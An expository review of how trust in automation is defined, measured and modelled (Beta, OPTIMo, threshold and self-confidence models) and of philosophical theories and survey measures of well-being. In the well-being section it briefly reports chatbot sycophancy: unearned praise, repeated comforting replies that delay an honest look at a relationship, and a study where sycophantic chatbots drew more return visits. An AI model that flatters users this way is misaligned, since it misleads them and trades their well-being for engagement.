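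The first answer, that the trust is in the manufacturer, seems right. A driver whose car brakes late because a sensor has worn out is disappointed, but if the company knowingly installed an inadequate sensor and hid the fact, it has betrayed the driver. The second answer shows only that people may adopt an attitude like trust towards a machine, not whether that attitude is fitting. The philosopher Zac Cogley argues that to feel betrayed is to feel that someone has violated an important relationship. On that account, a person who had confided in a chatbot for months could feel betrayed by it even if it had no will, good or bad, though few people would feel betrayed by a scooter.

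Lee and See's definition requires only that a person expects help, has something to lose and cannot be sure of the result. It does not require good will. An experiment in their review suggests that this attitude is real and somewhat different from trust in people. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller always took over, but some participants knew this while others believed it was another operator. Participants' trust was more closely related to delegation when they knew the controller was automatic. When they believed it was a person, delegation was related mainly to how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared.

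Engineers can therefore keep using the word "trust" as long as they do not read Baier's meaning into their figures. If the scooter's software puts a probability of 0.9 on high trust, it is estimating how likely the rider is to expect a good trip. The rider may have entrusted it with nothing more than the trip. Baier describes a babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents only left her in charge of the child. A car that starts to manage its passengers' moods when they trusted it only to steer could be criticised for the same reason.

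### Measures, and what else moves them

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, by watching what they do, or by recording signals from their bodies. Factors other than trust also affect each of these measures.

| Measure | Reading that suggests high trust | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with several items | A high total | Familiarity with the system, or a wish to please the researcher |
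| Single rating | A high number | A good mood after a success, or a generally trusting nature |
| Compliance | The person follows the advice | The person had already reached the same answer, or had no time to check |
| Takeovers | The person leaves the automation on | Overload, inattention, or not knowing that manual control is available |
| Gaze | A driver seldom checks the road | Tiredness, distraction or an empty road |
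| Skin conductance | Few or small rises | A calm temperament, or boredom |

One of the most widely used questionnaires is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements concern the system's reliability, while others, such as those about deception and integrity, seem closer to Baier's idea of trust. One is about familiarity with the system, and a user who knows from long experience that a system is bad would score high on that item. With the negative items reversed, totals run from 12 to 84, which is also the range of the trust questionnaire in the Colorado study. People with different attitudes can get the same total. For example, one person may find a system reliable but suspect its purpose, and another may find it honest but clumsy.

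A single rating is quicker, so people can give it repeatedly during a task, but it depends on how they understand the word "trust" and how readily they trust in general. Lee and See cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of other people. A rating of 5 may therefore mean different things for different people or in different countries.

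It is also unclear what level of reliability a trust rating of 5 out of 7 should correspond to. A common solution is to change the system and see whether the ratings follow. In one experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, participants reported their trust as the reliability of an automated aid fell from 100% to 67%, then to 50%, then to zero. This method avoids having to match each rating to a level of reliability, but it shows only whether trust moves in the right direction. For example, someone who barely trusts a nearly perfect system could trust it slightly more once it becomes perfect and still trust it far too little.

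Behavioural measures of trust do not always agree with what people say. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, but were more likely to reject the automated aid's help. The participants may have misreported their attitude, or something besides trust may have determined their behaviour. Lee and See suggest, for example, that people who work with automation may feel that the final responsibility is theirs alone.

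Careful study design can remove some of the other causes of compliance. Participants who agree with an AI's answer may have thought of it themselves, so researchers can ask for their answer first, then show them the AI's and count how often they switch. A switch is better evidence that the advice had an effect, but researchers still cannot tell whether the person trusted the AI or only doubted their own first answer.

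Takeovers are harder to interpret, because the evidence is often that the user did not take over. In the scooter example, where a high-trust rider presses the button in 10% of encounters and a low-trust rider in 60%, one encounter without a press raises the probability of high trust from 0.50 to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40), or about 0.69. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rider is on a phone call, which lowers the low-trust rate to 15% and leaves the high-trust rate at 10%. The same encounter then raises the probability only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 0.51. Software that has no data about the call will mistake a distracted rider for a trusting one, and its estimate of the probability of high trust will keep rising with each encounter that passes without a press during the call.

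Bodily signals could be measured continuously, even when the user does nothing. Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating trust in automation into driver state monitoring systems*, propose estimating drivers' trust with the kinds of sensors that production cars already use to detect drowsiness, fatigue and distraction. The existing hardware makes the idea practical, but these sensors will still respond to drowsiness and distraction when a designer wants to measure trust. A driver who stops looking at the road may be confident in the car or falling asleep, and the car should respond very differently in each case.

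Skin conductance, a measure of how easily the skin carries a small current, rises with sweating. Lee and See describe it as a physiological measure of emotion and discuss a gambling experiment that used it. Healthy participants' skin conductance rose before they made risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices, even when they could not yet say that the choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex showed no substantial response even to a large loss. Skin conductance might therefore reveal unease about a machine that a questionnaire would miss, but the experiment did not involve machines. In a car, a lorry pulling out ahead could cause the same rise as doubt about the brakes, so to infer trust from the signal, software would also need to know what had just happened on the road.

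### How far definitions and measures vary

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed research on appropriate trust, their general term for trust that fits what a system merits. They began with 1,697 articles published between 2012 and June 2022 and narrowed them to 65. The most common related term was "calibrated trust", in 16 papers, followed by "appropriate reliance" in eight and "warranted trust" in six. Researchers often use these terms interchangeably. Even for "appropriate trust", the review lists ten definitions. Some concern what people believe about a system, and others concern what they do with it.

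Measures of trust also vary. About 40% of the papers relied on self-reports, about 26% on behaviour, and about 20% on both. The other 14% offered a framework or theory without a user study. A third of the user studies measured trust only once, which is of little help to a designer who wants a running estimate.

The choice of definition can change the result. One paper in the review counts trust as appropriate whenever a person follows a model's correct prediction or rejects an incorrect one, and acknowledges that this is effectively the accuracy of the person's final decisions. Suppose an AI answers seven out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, and an expert answers all ten correctly without looking at its advice. Her answers match the AI's on the seven it got right and differ on the three it got wrong, so she gets a perfect score for appropriate trust. Someone with no expertise who followed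 the AI every time would score seven out of ten, even if he knew exactly how reliable it was.

Mehrotra and colleagues prefer to compare how trustworthy a person believes a system is with how trustworthy it actually is. That avoids the expert's misleading score, but the person's belief can still be right by luck, as when the shop with the polished website happens to sell good products. Trust is "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which excludes such luck. A researcher can test for this by making the system worse and checking whether people trust it less. If the shop's goods become shoddy and a visitor still trusts the website because of its design, that trust was never warranted, even though a questionnaire a week earlier would have shown trust at the right level.

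Mehrotra and colleagues recommend measuring both attitudes and behaviour, and accounting for personality, past experience and culture. Using two measures helps most when different things distort them. A rider may say she trusts the scooter out of politeness, and she may leave the button alone because she is on the phone, but politeness would not stop her from pressing it. If the two measures disagree, the software has reason to be less certain about her trust. Also measuring whether she watches the road would add much less, because a phone call that keeps her from pressing the button will probably also distract her from the road.

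## How trust changes over time: the mathematical models

A measurement of trust soon goes out of date. A rider who trusts the scooter at the start of a trip may trust it much less after it brakes late twice, so the software needs a formula for how trust changes between measurements. Guo and Yang point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) that most earlier studies took only a "snapshot" of trust, usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people can give the same answer even though one has been losing trust and the other gaining it.

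The formulas differ mainly in what they treat as the cause of changes in trust: the machine's record, the user's own results or the difficulty of the situation. So for the same drive, one formula can predict that trust will rise and another that it will fall.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang keep two running totals for each person, α for good experiences with the machine and β for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. Expected trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of α in the sum:

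expected trust = α / (α + β)

For a hypothetical user with α = 4 and β = 2, expected trust is 4/6, or 0.67. If each success adds 1 to α, the next success raises expected trust to 5/7, or 0.71. If each failure adds 2 to β, a failure instead lowers it to 4/8, or 0.50, and the machine then needs four successes in a row to bring it back to 0.67.

The model is named after the beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the two totals. The curve shows which ratings the user is likely to report, and it narrows as the totals grow. With totals of 4 and 2, its standard deviation is 0.18; with 40 and 20, it is 0.06. This narrowing comes entirely from the machine's record, so software that has logged dozens of successes and failures will attach a small margin of error to its estimate even if nobody has asked the user anything since the start.

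Earlier experiments had found three regularities in how trust changes, and Guo and Yang chose the formula partly because it reproduces them. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, call them continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. Continuity means that trust depends on what it was a moment before, which holds here because the totals carry over. Negativity bias means that failures usually change trust more than successes do. Stabilisation means that trust settles as a person gains experience. With totals of 40 and 20, for example, one failure lowers expected trust only from 0.67 to 0.65. (The update rule printed in the 2021 paper has success and failure the wrong way round. The rule given here follows the 2020 paper.)

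If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, expected trust eventually settles at a level that depends on r, on the value s of a success and on the value f of a failure:

long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If failures count twice as much as successes (s = 1, f = 2), trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.82, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.54. Trust settles at the machine's actual reliability only if a person weights successes and failures equally. In the model, anyone who weights failures more heavily will keep trusting the machine too little, however much experience they gain. Part of this gap may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates their trust at 0.82 does not necessarily expect the machine to succeed 82% of the time.

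Stabilisation also makes modelled trust slow to adjust when the machine changes. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability never changes, but a software update could make a car worse overnight. In their model, a user with totals of 40 and 20 would need to see ten failures in a row before expected trust fell to 0.50. A real driver might lose trust much sooner, especially after hearing about the update.

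To test the model, Guo and Yang used ratings from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' own threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang treated each person in turn as a newcomer and used the other 38 to estimate which parameter values were common. They gave the model the newcomer's first 10 ratings and then one rating in every 10. Its root mean square error, a measure that counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray.

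The model's accuracy depended partly on how often it received new ratings. The error was 0.059 with a new rating every 2 trials and 0.085 with one every 25. Lengthening the initial run of ratings from 5 trials to 40 lowered the error less, from 0.076 to 0.068. Guo and Yang did not compare their model with the simplest prediction, that trust stays at the level the user last reported. Most people's ratings levelled off after the early trials, so that prediction might have done well.

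The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the three regularities, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust whatever the drones did. With the invented weights used above, a disbeliever would soon begin to trust the drones. At totals of 1 and 5, expected trust is 0.17, and a success raises it to 0.29 while a failure lowers it only to 0.13. To reproduce a disbeliever's persistently low trust, the software has to give successes almost no weight.

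The model also needs to receive data on whether the machine succeeded immediately after each task. Guo and Yang give an example in which this would be difficult. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has since moved. The person discovers the mistake at the doctor's office, and the robot may have no record of it.

### Adding what the user does

The Beta model predicts the same trust for two users who have the same parameters and work with the same machine, even if one of them repeatedly takes over the controls. Xu and Dudek's 2015 model, OPTIMo, treats that behaviour as evidence of how much the user trusts the machine. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities and repeated at each time step.

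Hussein and colleagues treat the user's previous trust and the machine's current and previous performance as causes of trust. They treat interventions and any trust ratings as evidence of it. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), performance and intervention are each 0 or 1, and users can report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or rate it between 0 and 1.

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) divides the trust scale into bins and computes a probability for each. In an invented example with three bins, a failure by the robot moves 40% of the probability in each of the high and medium bins down one bin. Users with low trust intervene 60% of the time, those with medium trust 30% and those with high trust 10%.

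| | Low trust (0.2) | Medium trust (0.5) | High trust (0.8) | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| After the failure | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| If the user then intervenes | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| If the user does not intervene | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

After the same failure, the estimates for the two users differ by 0.17. The Beta model would keep them identical until one user gave a rating. The estimate for the user who did nothing ends up close to where it started, but that user may not have noticed the failure.

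Xu and Dudek tested their personalised models on data from a large group of roboticists who supervised an autonomous robot. Xu reports that OPTIMo predicted trust more accurately than several existing models. But roboticists know more than most users about why robots fail, so OPTIMo may not predict other people's trust as accurately.

In Guo and Yang's comparison, OPTIMo had an average error of 0.139, almost twice that of the Beta model. This is weak evidence against OPTIMo as Xu and Dudek designed it, because Guo and Yang removed its intervention input so that all the models would use only the drones' record. They attribute part of the gap to OPTIMo's linear update. Under a linear rule, a late failure lowers trust as much as an early one, so the model fits poorly when people's trust levels off.

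### When a driver switches the automation off

A car's designers may care less about a driver's trust rating than about whether the driver will take over in the next few seconds. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, predict this from the driver's trust, perceived risk of an accident and workload. Akash and colleagues allowed trust only two levels, but here each state can take any value on a continuous scale and only reliance is either on or off. Each state follows a linear equation, which for trust is:

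T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

T(k) is trust at step k, and d(k) is 1 on a difficult stretch of road and 0 otherwise. The parameter a sets how much of the present trust carries over to the next step, b is the effect of a difficult road, and c is a constant added at every step. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if at least one of three conditions holds: trust is above the driver's own threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Each of the three states (trust, perceived risk and workload) has three parameters and a threshold, so the model has 12 parameters per driver.

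Consider an invented driver with a = 0.9, b = −0.02 and c = 0.08. Her trust settles at 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8 on easy roads and at (0.08 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.6 on hard roads. She enters a construction zone with her trust at 0.8, which is 0.2 above its new resting level, and the gap shrinks by 10% at each step. Her trust is 0.78 after one step, 0.71 after six and just under 0.70 after seven. If her threshold is 0.7 and neither of the other two conditions is met, she switches the automation off at step seven.

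The timing depends heavily on a. If a were 0.99 and the two resting levels stayed the same, she would not switch off until step 69, and by then she might have left the zone. Jeevanandam and Jain used one-second steps and found values of a close to 1 for trust.

Because one condition is enough, a driver in the model can also use automation she distrusts. If the construction zone raised this driver's workload above the threshold, she would leave the automation on, like the driver in heavy rain with two fighting children.

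The researchers collected data from 16 people in a driving simulator. Each made one continuous trip through a city, with construction zones where animated workers were on the road and traffic had to merge into the left lane. After driving manually for a while, participants could turn the automation on or off whenever they liked. At some red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused while they rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident. The automation never made a mistake, but nobody told participants that it wouldn't.

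In the Beta model, trust in a machine that makes no errors can only rise. But in the nine models that best fitted the drivers' ratings, construction zones lowered trust on average, and raised perceived risk and workload. Trust may therefore respond to possible failures as well as past ones. Another possibility is that drivers asked for their "current level of trust" judged how well the car would handle the stretch of road ahead.

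Jeevanandam and Jain considered a model good if its error was at most 0.1 for all three states and it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. Nine of the 16 models met the first standard and 13 met the second, but only seven met both. The researchers tested each model on the same drive they had fitted it to, so these figures don't measure how well it would predict a driver's behavior on a new drive. In three of the 13, no state crossed a threshold, so the model predicted no change in reliance. Two of these three scored 100% because those drivers never changed their reliance.

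Where reliance did change, the predictions mostly depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one participant, probably because the drivers had no second task to keep them busy.

The researchers ran a harder test on the seven drivers whose models met both standards. They refitted each model using only the first half of the drive, then used it to predict the second half. Only one model kept all three errors within 0.1. Four still predicted reliance correctly more than 80% of the time, but two did so only 41% and 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. One of those two drivers had given the same workload rating throughout the first half, so the model had no evidence of how that driver's workload changes. The most encouraging result was for another driver, whose model used seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving to predict all three takeovers in the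 second half.

Knowing a person's threshold would also make their ratings easier to interpret, since people use rating scales differently. Jeevanandam and Jain compare a driver whose trust is 0.9 and whose threshold is 0.3 with one whose trust is 0.5 and whose threshold is 0.4. They propose giving the first driver more warning before a stretch of road the car may not be able to handle, because people who trust automation too much tend to take over badly.

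### Trust and self-confidence together

Jeevanandam and Jain's model leaves out drivers' confidence in their own skill. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) adds self-confidence as a second hidden state alongside trust. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to data from the Purdue study mentioned earlier, in which 340 participants played ten rounds of an online game, steering a penguin past six obstacles. Before each round, players chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", and after each round they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence. The assistant only strengthened or weakened the effect of their mouse movements, so it helped some players and hindered others.

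The model is a POMDP without a reward, which means that it estimates hidden states but does not choose actions. Trust and self-confidence are each high or low. They shift from round to round depending on whether the player had more or fewer collisions, whether the player was faster or slower, and how the assistant scaled the mouse. The fitted model gives these probabilities that a player will turn the assistant on:

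| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | About half | 89% |

Trust almost fully determined players' choices when they were confident in themselves, but when they were not, their choices were close to 50/50 at either level of trust.

This contradicts an older rule, based on Lee and Moray's 1994 work, that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. By that rule, players with high trust and low self-confidence should nearly always turn the assistant on. Williams and colleagues compared how well the rule and their model distinguished rounds in which players used the assistant from rounds in which they did not. Given a random round of each kind, the model assigned the higher probability of use to the correct one 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the rule and 50% for guessing.

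The model has 152 parameters, fitted to data from the same players used in this comparison. This gives it an advantage over a simple rule, although Williams and colleagues found no sign of overfitting when they trained the model on half the players and tested it on the other half.

The result for players with low self-confidence is less certain than it appears in the table. The fitting procedure does not name the hidden states, so Williams and colleagues labelled them "high trust" or "low trust" by how often players in each state used the assistant. The labels are safe at high self-confidence, where the two rates are 10% and 89%, but at low self-confidence the rates are almost equal, which leaves little basis for telling the states apart as high and low trust. Players who reported high trust generally used the assistant often. However, among players who reported low trust, those with low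 self-confidence were 12% more likely to use it than those with high self-confidence. Trust alone therefore does not predict reliance, even if it matters more for unconfident players than the fitted model implies.

Self-confidence also seemed to affect how trust changed. When confident players have fewer collisions and a faster time, the model predicts that their trust in the assistant will very probably stay the same. Trust often changed in players with low self-confidence, and Williams and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether players credit the assistant or themselves. The Beta model cannot represent this distinction, because it counts every success as the machine's.

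### New users and new tasks

A product that uses any of these models starts with no data about a new user. The models differ in how much data they need from that user.

| Model | What changes trust | What the software needs from a new user | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model (Guo and Yang) | The machine's successes and failures | A short run of ratings, then occasional ones | The next trust rating |
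| OPTIMo | The machine's performance | Enough interventions and ratings to train a personal version | A probability for each level of trust |
| Threshold model (Jeevanandam and Jain) | The difficulty of the road | Several minutes of driving, with ratings at stops | Trust, perceived risk, workload and reliance |
| Trust and self-confidence model (Williams and colleagues) | The user's results and the kind of assistance | Choices about reliance and ratings of self-confidence | Whether each state is high or low, and reliance |

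The published errors do not show which of these models predicts trust best, because the tests differed. Guo and Yang corrected their predictions with a new rating every 10 trials. Jeevanandam and Jain predicted trust from the first rating to the end of the drive without correction, but in the main test they had already fitted the model to that drive.

The Beta model has the best evidence that it works for new users. It starts from parameter values that were common among earlier users and adjusts them whenever the new user gives a rating. Guo and Yang tested this by treating each participant as a new user. But all 39 participants did the same task with the same kind of drone, in a session of about an hour, so the test does not show whether the values would apply to older users or to months of use.

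Williams and colleagues go further and assume that one set of probabilities suits everybody. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* takes a middle course by grouping the participants in its 51-person swarm study whose trust changed in similar ways. Its equations let trust respond at different rates to good and bad performance, and a new user could be given the parameters of a suitable group. The researchers suggest that this could make it possible to monitor trust with little self-reporting. The software would still need some evidence of which group a new user belongs to.

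A model may also need to predict trust when a system takes on a new task. A driver who has built up totals of 40 and 20 with a car's lane-keeping has some relevant experience when the same car starts to detect cyclists. Copying the totals would treat the two tasks as equally easy for the car, while resetting them would ignore that experience. *TIP* (2023) cites work by Soh and colleagues that treats trust as a function over many tasks. According to Guo and colleagues, Soh's group used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar values. If a robot picks up a glass safely, such a model would raise predicted trust in its handling of a cup more than in its driving. To work well, the model needs a measure of how similar the tasks seem to the user, which may differ from how similar they seem to an engineer.

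People can also form trust in a machine before they have used it. *TIP* models teams of several people and several robots, and is inspired by online markets, where buyers can learn a seller's reputation without having bought from them. In the Beta model, only the starting totals can reflect what a new user has heard about the machine, and the software would have to obtain that information.

Models that count successes are harder to apply to chatbots. The drones' operators could find out whether an alert had been correct, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never learn whether the answer was right, so their trust may depend on how good it seemed. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which perceived performance contributes to an early rise in trust, which then levels off. This resembles the stabilisation in the drone study,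 but a simulation only shows what its assumptions imply. Testing whether real users' trust follows the same curve would require repeated ratings from them.

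## What well-being is, and how it is measured

A user can rightly trust a system and still be worse off for using it. A gambler may correctly expect a betting app to pay out on time while he loses his savings on it. A designer who wants software to benefit its users therefore has to estimate their well-being as well as their trust.

Well-being is how well a person's life, or a stretch of it, goes for that person. This makes it different from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps without being good for the donor. People often use the word to mean health, but philosophers treat health as only one part of well-being. They disagree about what else belongs to it, which affects what a machine would have to measure.

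### Pleasure, desires and lists

Most philosophers divide theories of well-being into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and criticises this classification. According to hedonistic theories, what is best for people is whatever makes their lives happiest. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever best fulfils their desires throughout their lives. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

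Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism is the easiest to quantify. He judged pleasures by their intensity and duration, so on a simple reading, one hour of pleasure at an intensity of 4 is worth as much as two hours at 2. Critics object that an oyster with very faint pleasures would then have a better life than a fulfilled human being if it lived long enough. Some hedonists accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill instead added quality as a third property, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outweigh any amount of basic animal pleasure. An AI system that used Mill's theory to measure well-being would have to identify what a person was enjoying as well as how much they were enjoying it.

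Desire theories owe much of their popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and compare between people. Choices were easier to observe, and economists could infer preferences from them. But if well-being is the number of desires a person fulfils, it can be raised by creating and fulfilling new ones. Parfit imagines a free, highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for it and can always satisfy that desire. This adds 365 fulfilled desires a year without making the addict's life better. By the same count, a phone app that made its users crave notifications and then supplied them would raise their well-being.

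Desire theorists can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But even these desires can be a poor guide to well-being when someone knows too little about the alternatives, like a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and cannot imagine working as a gardener. Many theorists therefore count only the desires that a fully informed person would have. Limited knowledge is also a problem for software that learns preferences from choices, because users choose only from the options they know about.

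Objective lists often include knowledge and friendship, and may include autonomy. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, PERMA, consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist, since they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which items on the list, such as friendship, benefit people only if they want or enjoy them.

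### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, for the rest of their lives. They would not know they were attached to it, and it would never break down. If only experience matters, they should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

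Desire theories and objective lists can both explain why. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants from the machine, because she never actually writes one. She also gains no friends or knowledge of the world, which are goods on an objective list, however convincing the people she seems to meet.

The strongest reply to Nozick's argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it. A reader who keeps checking whether she is enjoying her book cannot lose herself in it. People therefore have more pleasure if they value books, friends and achievements for their own sake. Anyone with that habit will recoil from the experience machine, even if pleasure is the only thing that benefits them. This reply weakens Nozick's argument but does not refute it, because a habit of valuing real achievements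 can be both useful and correct.

Other philosophers agree that only conscious experience can benefit a person but think that more than pleasure makes experience valuable. On their view, seeing a great painting might be worth more than an equally pleasant hour in a warm bath. Another reply is that really writing a novel is a different experience from seeming to write one, even if the writer cannot tell them apart. Anyone who gives this reply concedes a lot to Nozick, because if facts outside the mind can change what an experience is without the person noticing, there is little reason to deny that they can also directly change how good her life is.

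Suppose a device could read a person's mind perfectly. If hedonism is true, the device could measure well-being completely by recording every pleasure and pain over a lifetime. If only experiences matter, but pleasure is not the only valuable kind, the device would record everything relevant, but someone would still have to decide which experiences are worth more. If a desire theory is true, the device could detect a desire but not whether it had been fulfilled. If friendship is an objective good, the device could detect a person's affection for a friend but not whether the friend returned it.

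A chatbot's praise can create the same gap on a small scale. Suppose chatbots tell two writers that their novels are brilliant. One novel is brilliant and the other is dull, but both writers believe the praise and are equally delighted. The device would give the same reading for both. According to hedonism, they are equally well off for as long as the delight lasts. According to a desire theory, the writer of the dull novel is worse off, because she wanted to write a good book and has not.

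The choice of theory matters more for a system that advises people about their marriages or keeps them company every evening than it does for a scooter. A short scooter trip affects the rider mainly through comfort, safety and arriving on time. She enjoys or wants all of these, and most objective lists include nothing else relevant to the trip.

### Pain, mood and other things that are not well-being

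Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use three cases in *Position* to distinguish well-being from momentary feeling. A woman in labour may be in severe pain but extremely happy. An athlete may be physically uncomfortable in the gym but proud of setting a personal record. A smoker may enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit and worrying about his health. The smoker would score highest on a measure of only bodily pleasure and pain.

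These cases count against a single scale from pain to happiness, since the woman in labour would belong at both ends of it. None of them refutes hedonism, though. Her joy is a pleasure too, and a hedonist who counts every feeling over a whole life can agree that the cigarette is bad for the smoker if it makes him suffer later. A desire theorist can point out that he wants the cigarette now but would rather be a non-smoker.

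The smoker also shows why mood is a poor substitute for well-being. His mood is good for the few minutes that the cigarette lasts. Other common substitutes fail in different ways:

- Satisfaction with a service concerns the service. A rider may be fully satisfied with a smooth, punctual trip to a funeral on the worst day of her year.
- Approval of an answer shows which reply someone liked. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is comforting, but over several weeks they can delay an honest look at the relationship.
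- Engagement is how much people use a product. It rises when a product is useful, and also when people cannot stop using it.
- Mental health is a narrower condition that affects how the rest of life goes. Someone with no symptoms of depression or anxiety may still be lonely or poor, and someone with a long-term condition may have a life that goes well.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. People with the more sycophantic chatbots were more likely to return to them, but reported less satisfaction with their in-person social contact. A company that measured engagement by return visits would have rated the more sycophantic chatbots as more successful. The study measured only one part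 of well-being, so it does not show that these people's lives were going worse overall.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure well-being by asking people about it. The main instruments differ in what people rate and in the period their answers cover.

| Instrument | What people rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal | Life as a whole |
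| PERMA Profiler | 23 questions on Seligman's five goods, health, loneliness and negative emotion | Life in general |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | Five statements, such as that they have felt calm and relaxed | The past two weeks |
| OECD questions on feelings | Up to nine questions, such as how happy, worried or tired they felt | Yesterday |
| Satisfaction with Travel Scale | Nine pairs of opposites, some about feelings and some about the quality of the travel | A trip, or a person's usual travel |
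| Momentary sampling | How they feel when their phone prompts them | The present moment |

Each type of question suits one theory better than the others. Momentary sampling suits hedonism best because it records feelings as they occur. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories which equate well-being with life satisfaction are desire theories, since people judge their whole lives by comparing them with what they want. If so, the Satisfaction with Life Scale suits desire theories. The PERMA Profiler is based on a list of goods.

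The match is imperfect because all of these instruments record only what people think and feel. A man whose friends secretly despise him can truthfully answer that he feels loved, and a person in Nozick's machine could get the highest score on every questionnaire in the table. Researchers need other evidence to measure goods outside the mind, and Ruan and colleagues propose combining self-reports with behavioural and administrative records.

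The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of its updated guidelines for national statistics offices, treats subjective well-being as one component of a broader well-being that also includes income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections. Subjective well-being has three parts: people's evaluation of their lives, their feelings, and eudaimonia, roughly the sense of living a worthwhile life. By 2023, nearly 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys.

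The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends three questions for any survey, which together take about a minute. People rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with life as a whole "these days", how worthwhile the things they do are, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. If there is room for only one question, the OECD recommends the one on life satisfaction. It tells interviewers that the answer should be a considered judgement, not a report of current emotional state.

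The woman in labour would score poorly on the pain question for that week, although she might call it the best week of her life. The OECD does not add the three answers together, so it avoids the mistake of subtracting her pain from her satisfaction.

Feelings need more questions, partly because people can be both happy and worried on the same day. The OECD therefore recommends rating positive and negative feelings separately. In its full set, four questions concern positive feelings and five concern negative ones, and researchers can subtract the average negative score from the average positive score:

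affect balance = average positive score − average negative score

An invented respondent rates herself 7 for happy, 5 for calm, 6 for joyful and 6 for smiling or laughing, an average of 6. Her negative ratings are 4 for worried, 2 for sad, 1 for angry, 6 for tired and 7 for stressed, an average of 4. Her balance, the positive average minus the negative one, is +2. Someone who averaged 3 on the positive questions and 1 on the negative ones would also get +2, despite reporting much weaker feelings of both kinds. Because tiredness counts as a negative feeling, an athlete's balance would probably drop after a good training session.

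Questions about yesterday's feelings suit countries better than individuals, because yesterday may have been unusual for any one respondent. Unusual days average out in large samples, so the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000. Software with a single user could instead ask her the same questions on many days, but it would need weeks to get a fair picture of her typical feelings.

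The OECD's guidelines treat the time-use diary as the best way for population surveys to measure feelings as people experience them. Respondents list what they did during the day and rate how pleasant each episode was, from −3 to +3, as soon afterwards as possible. One such rating after a scooter trip would measure how pleasant the trip was, but it would give less information than the travel scale and would not show whether the rider's life was going well.

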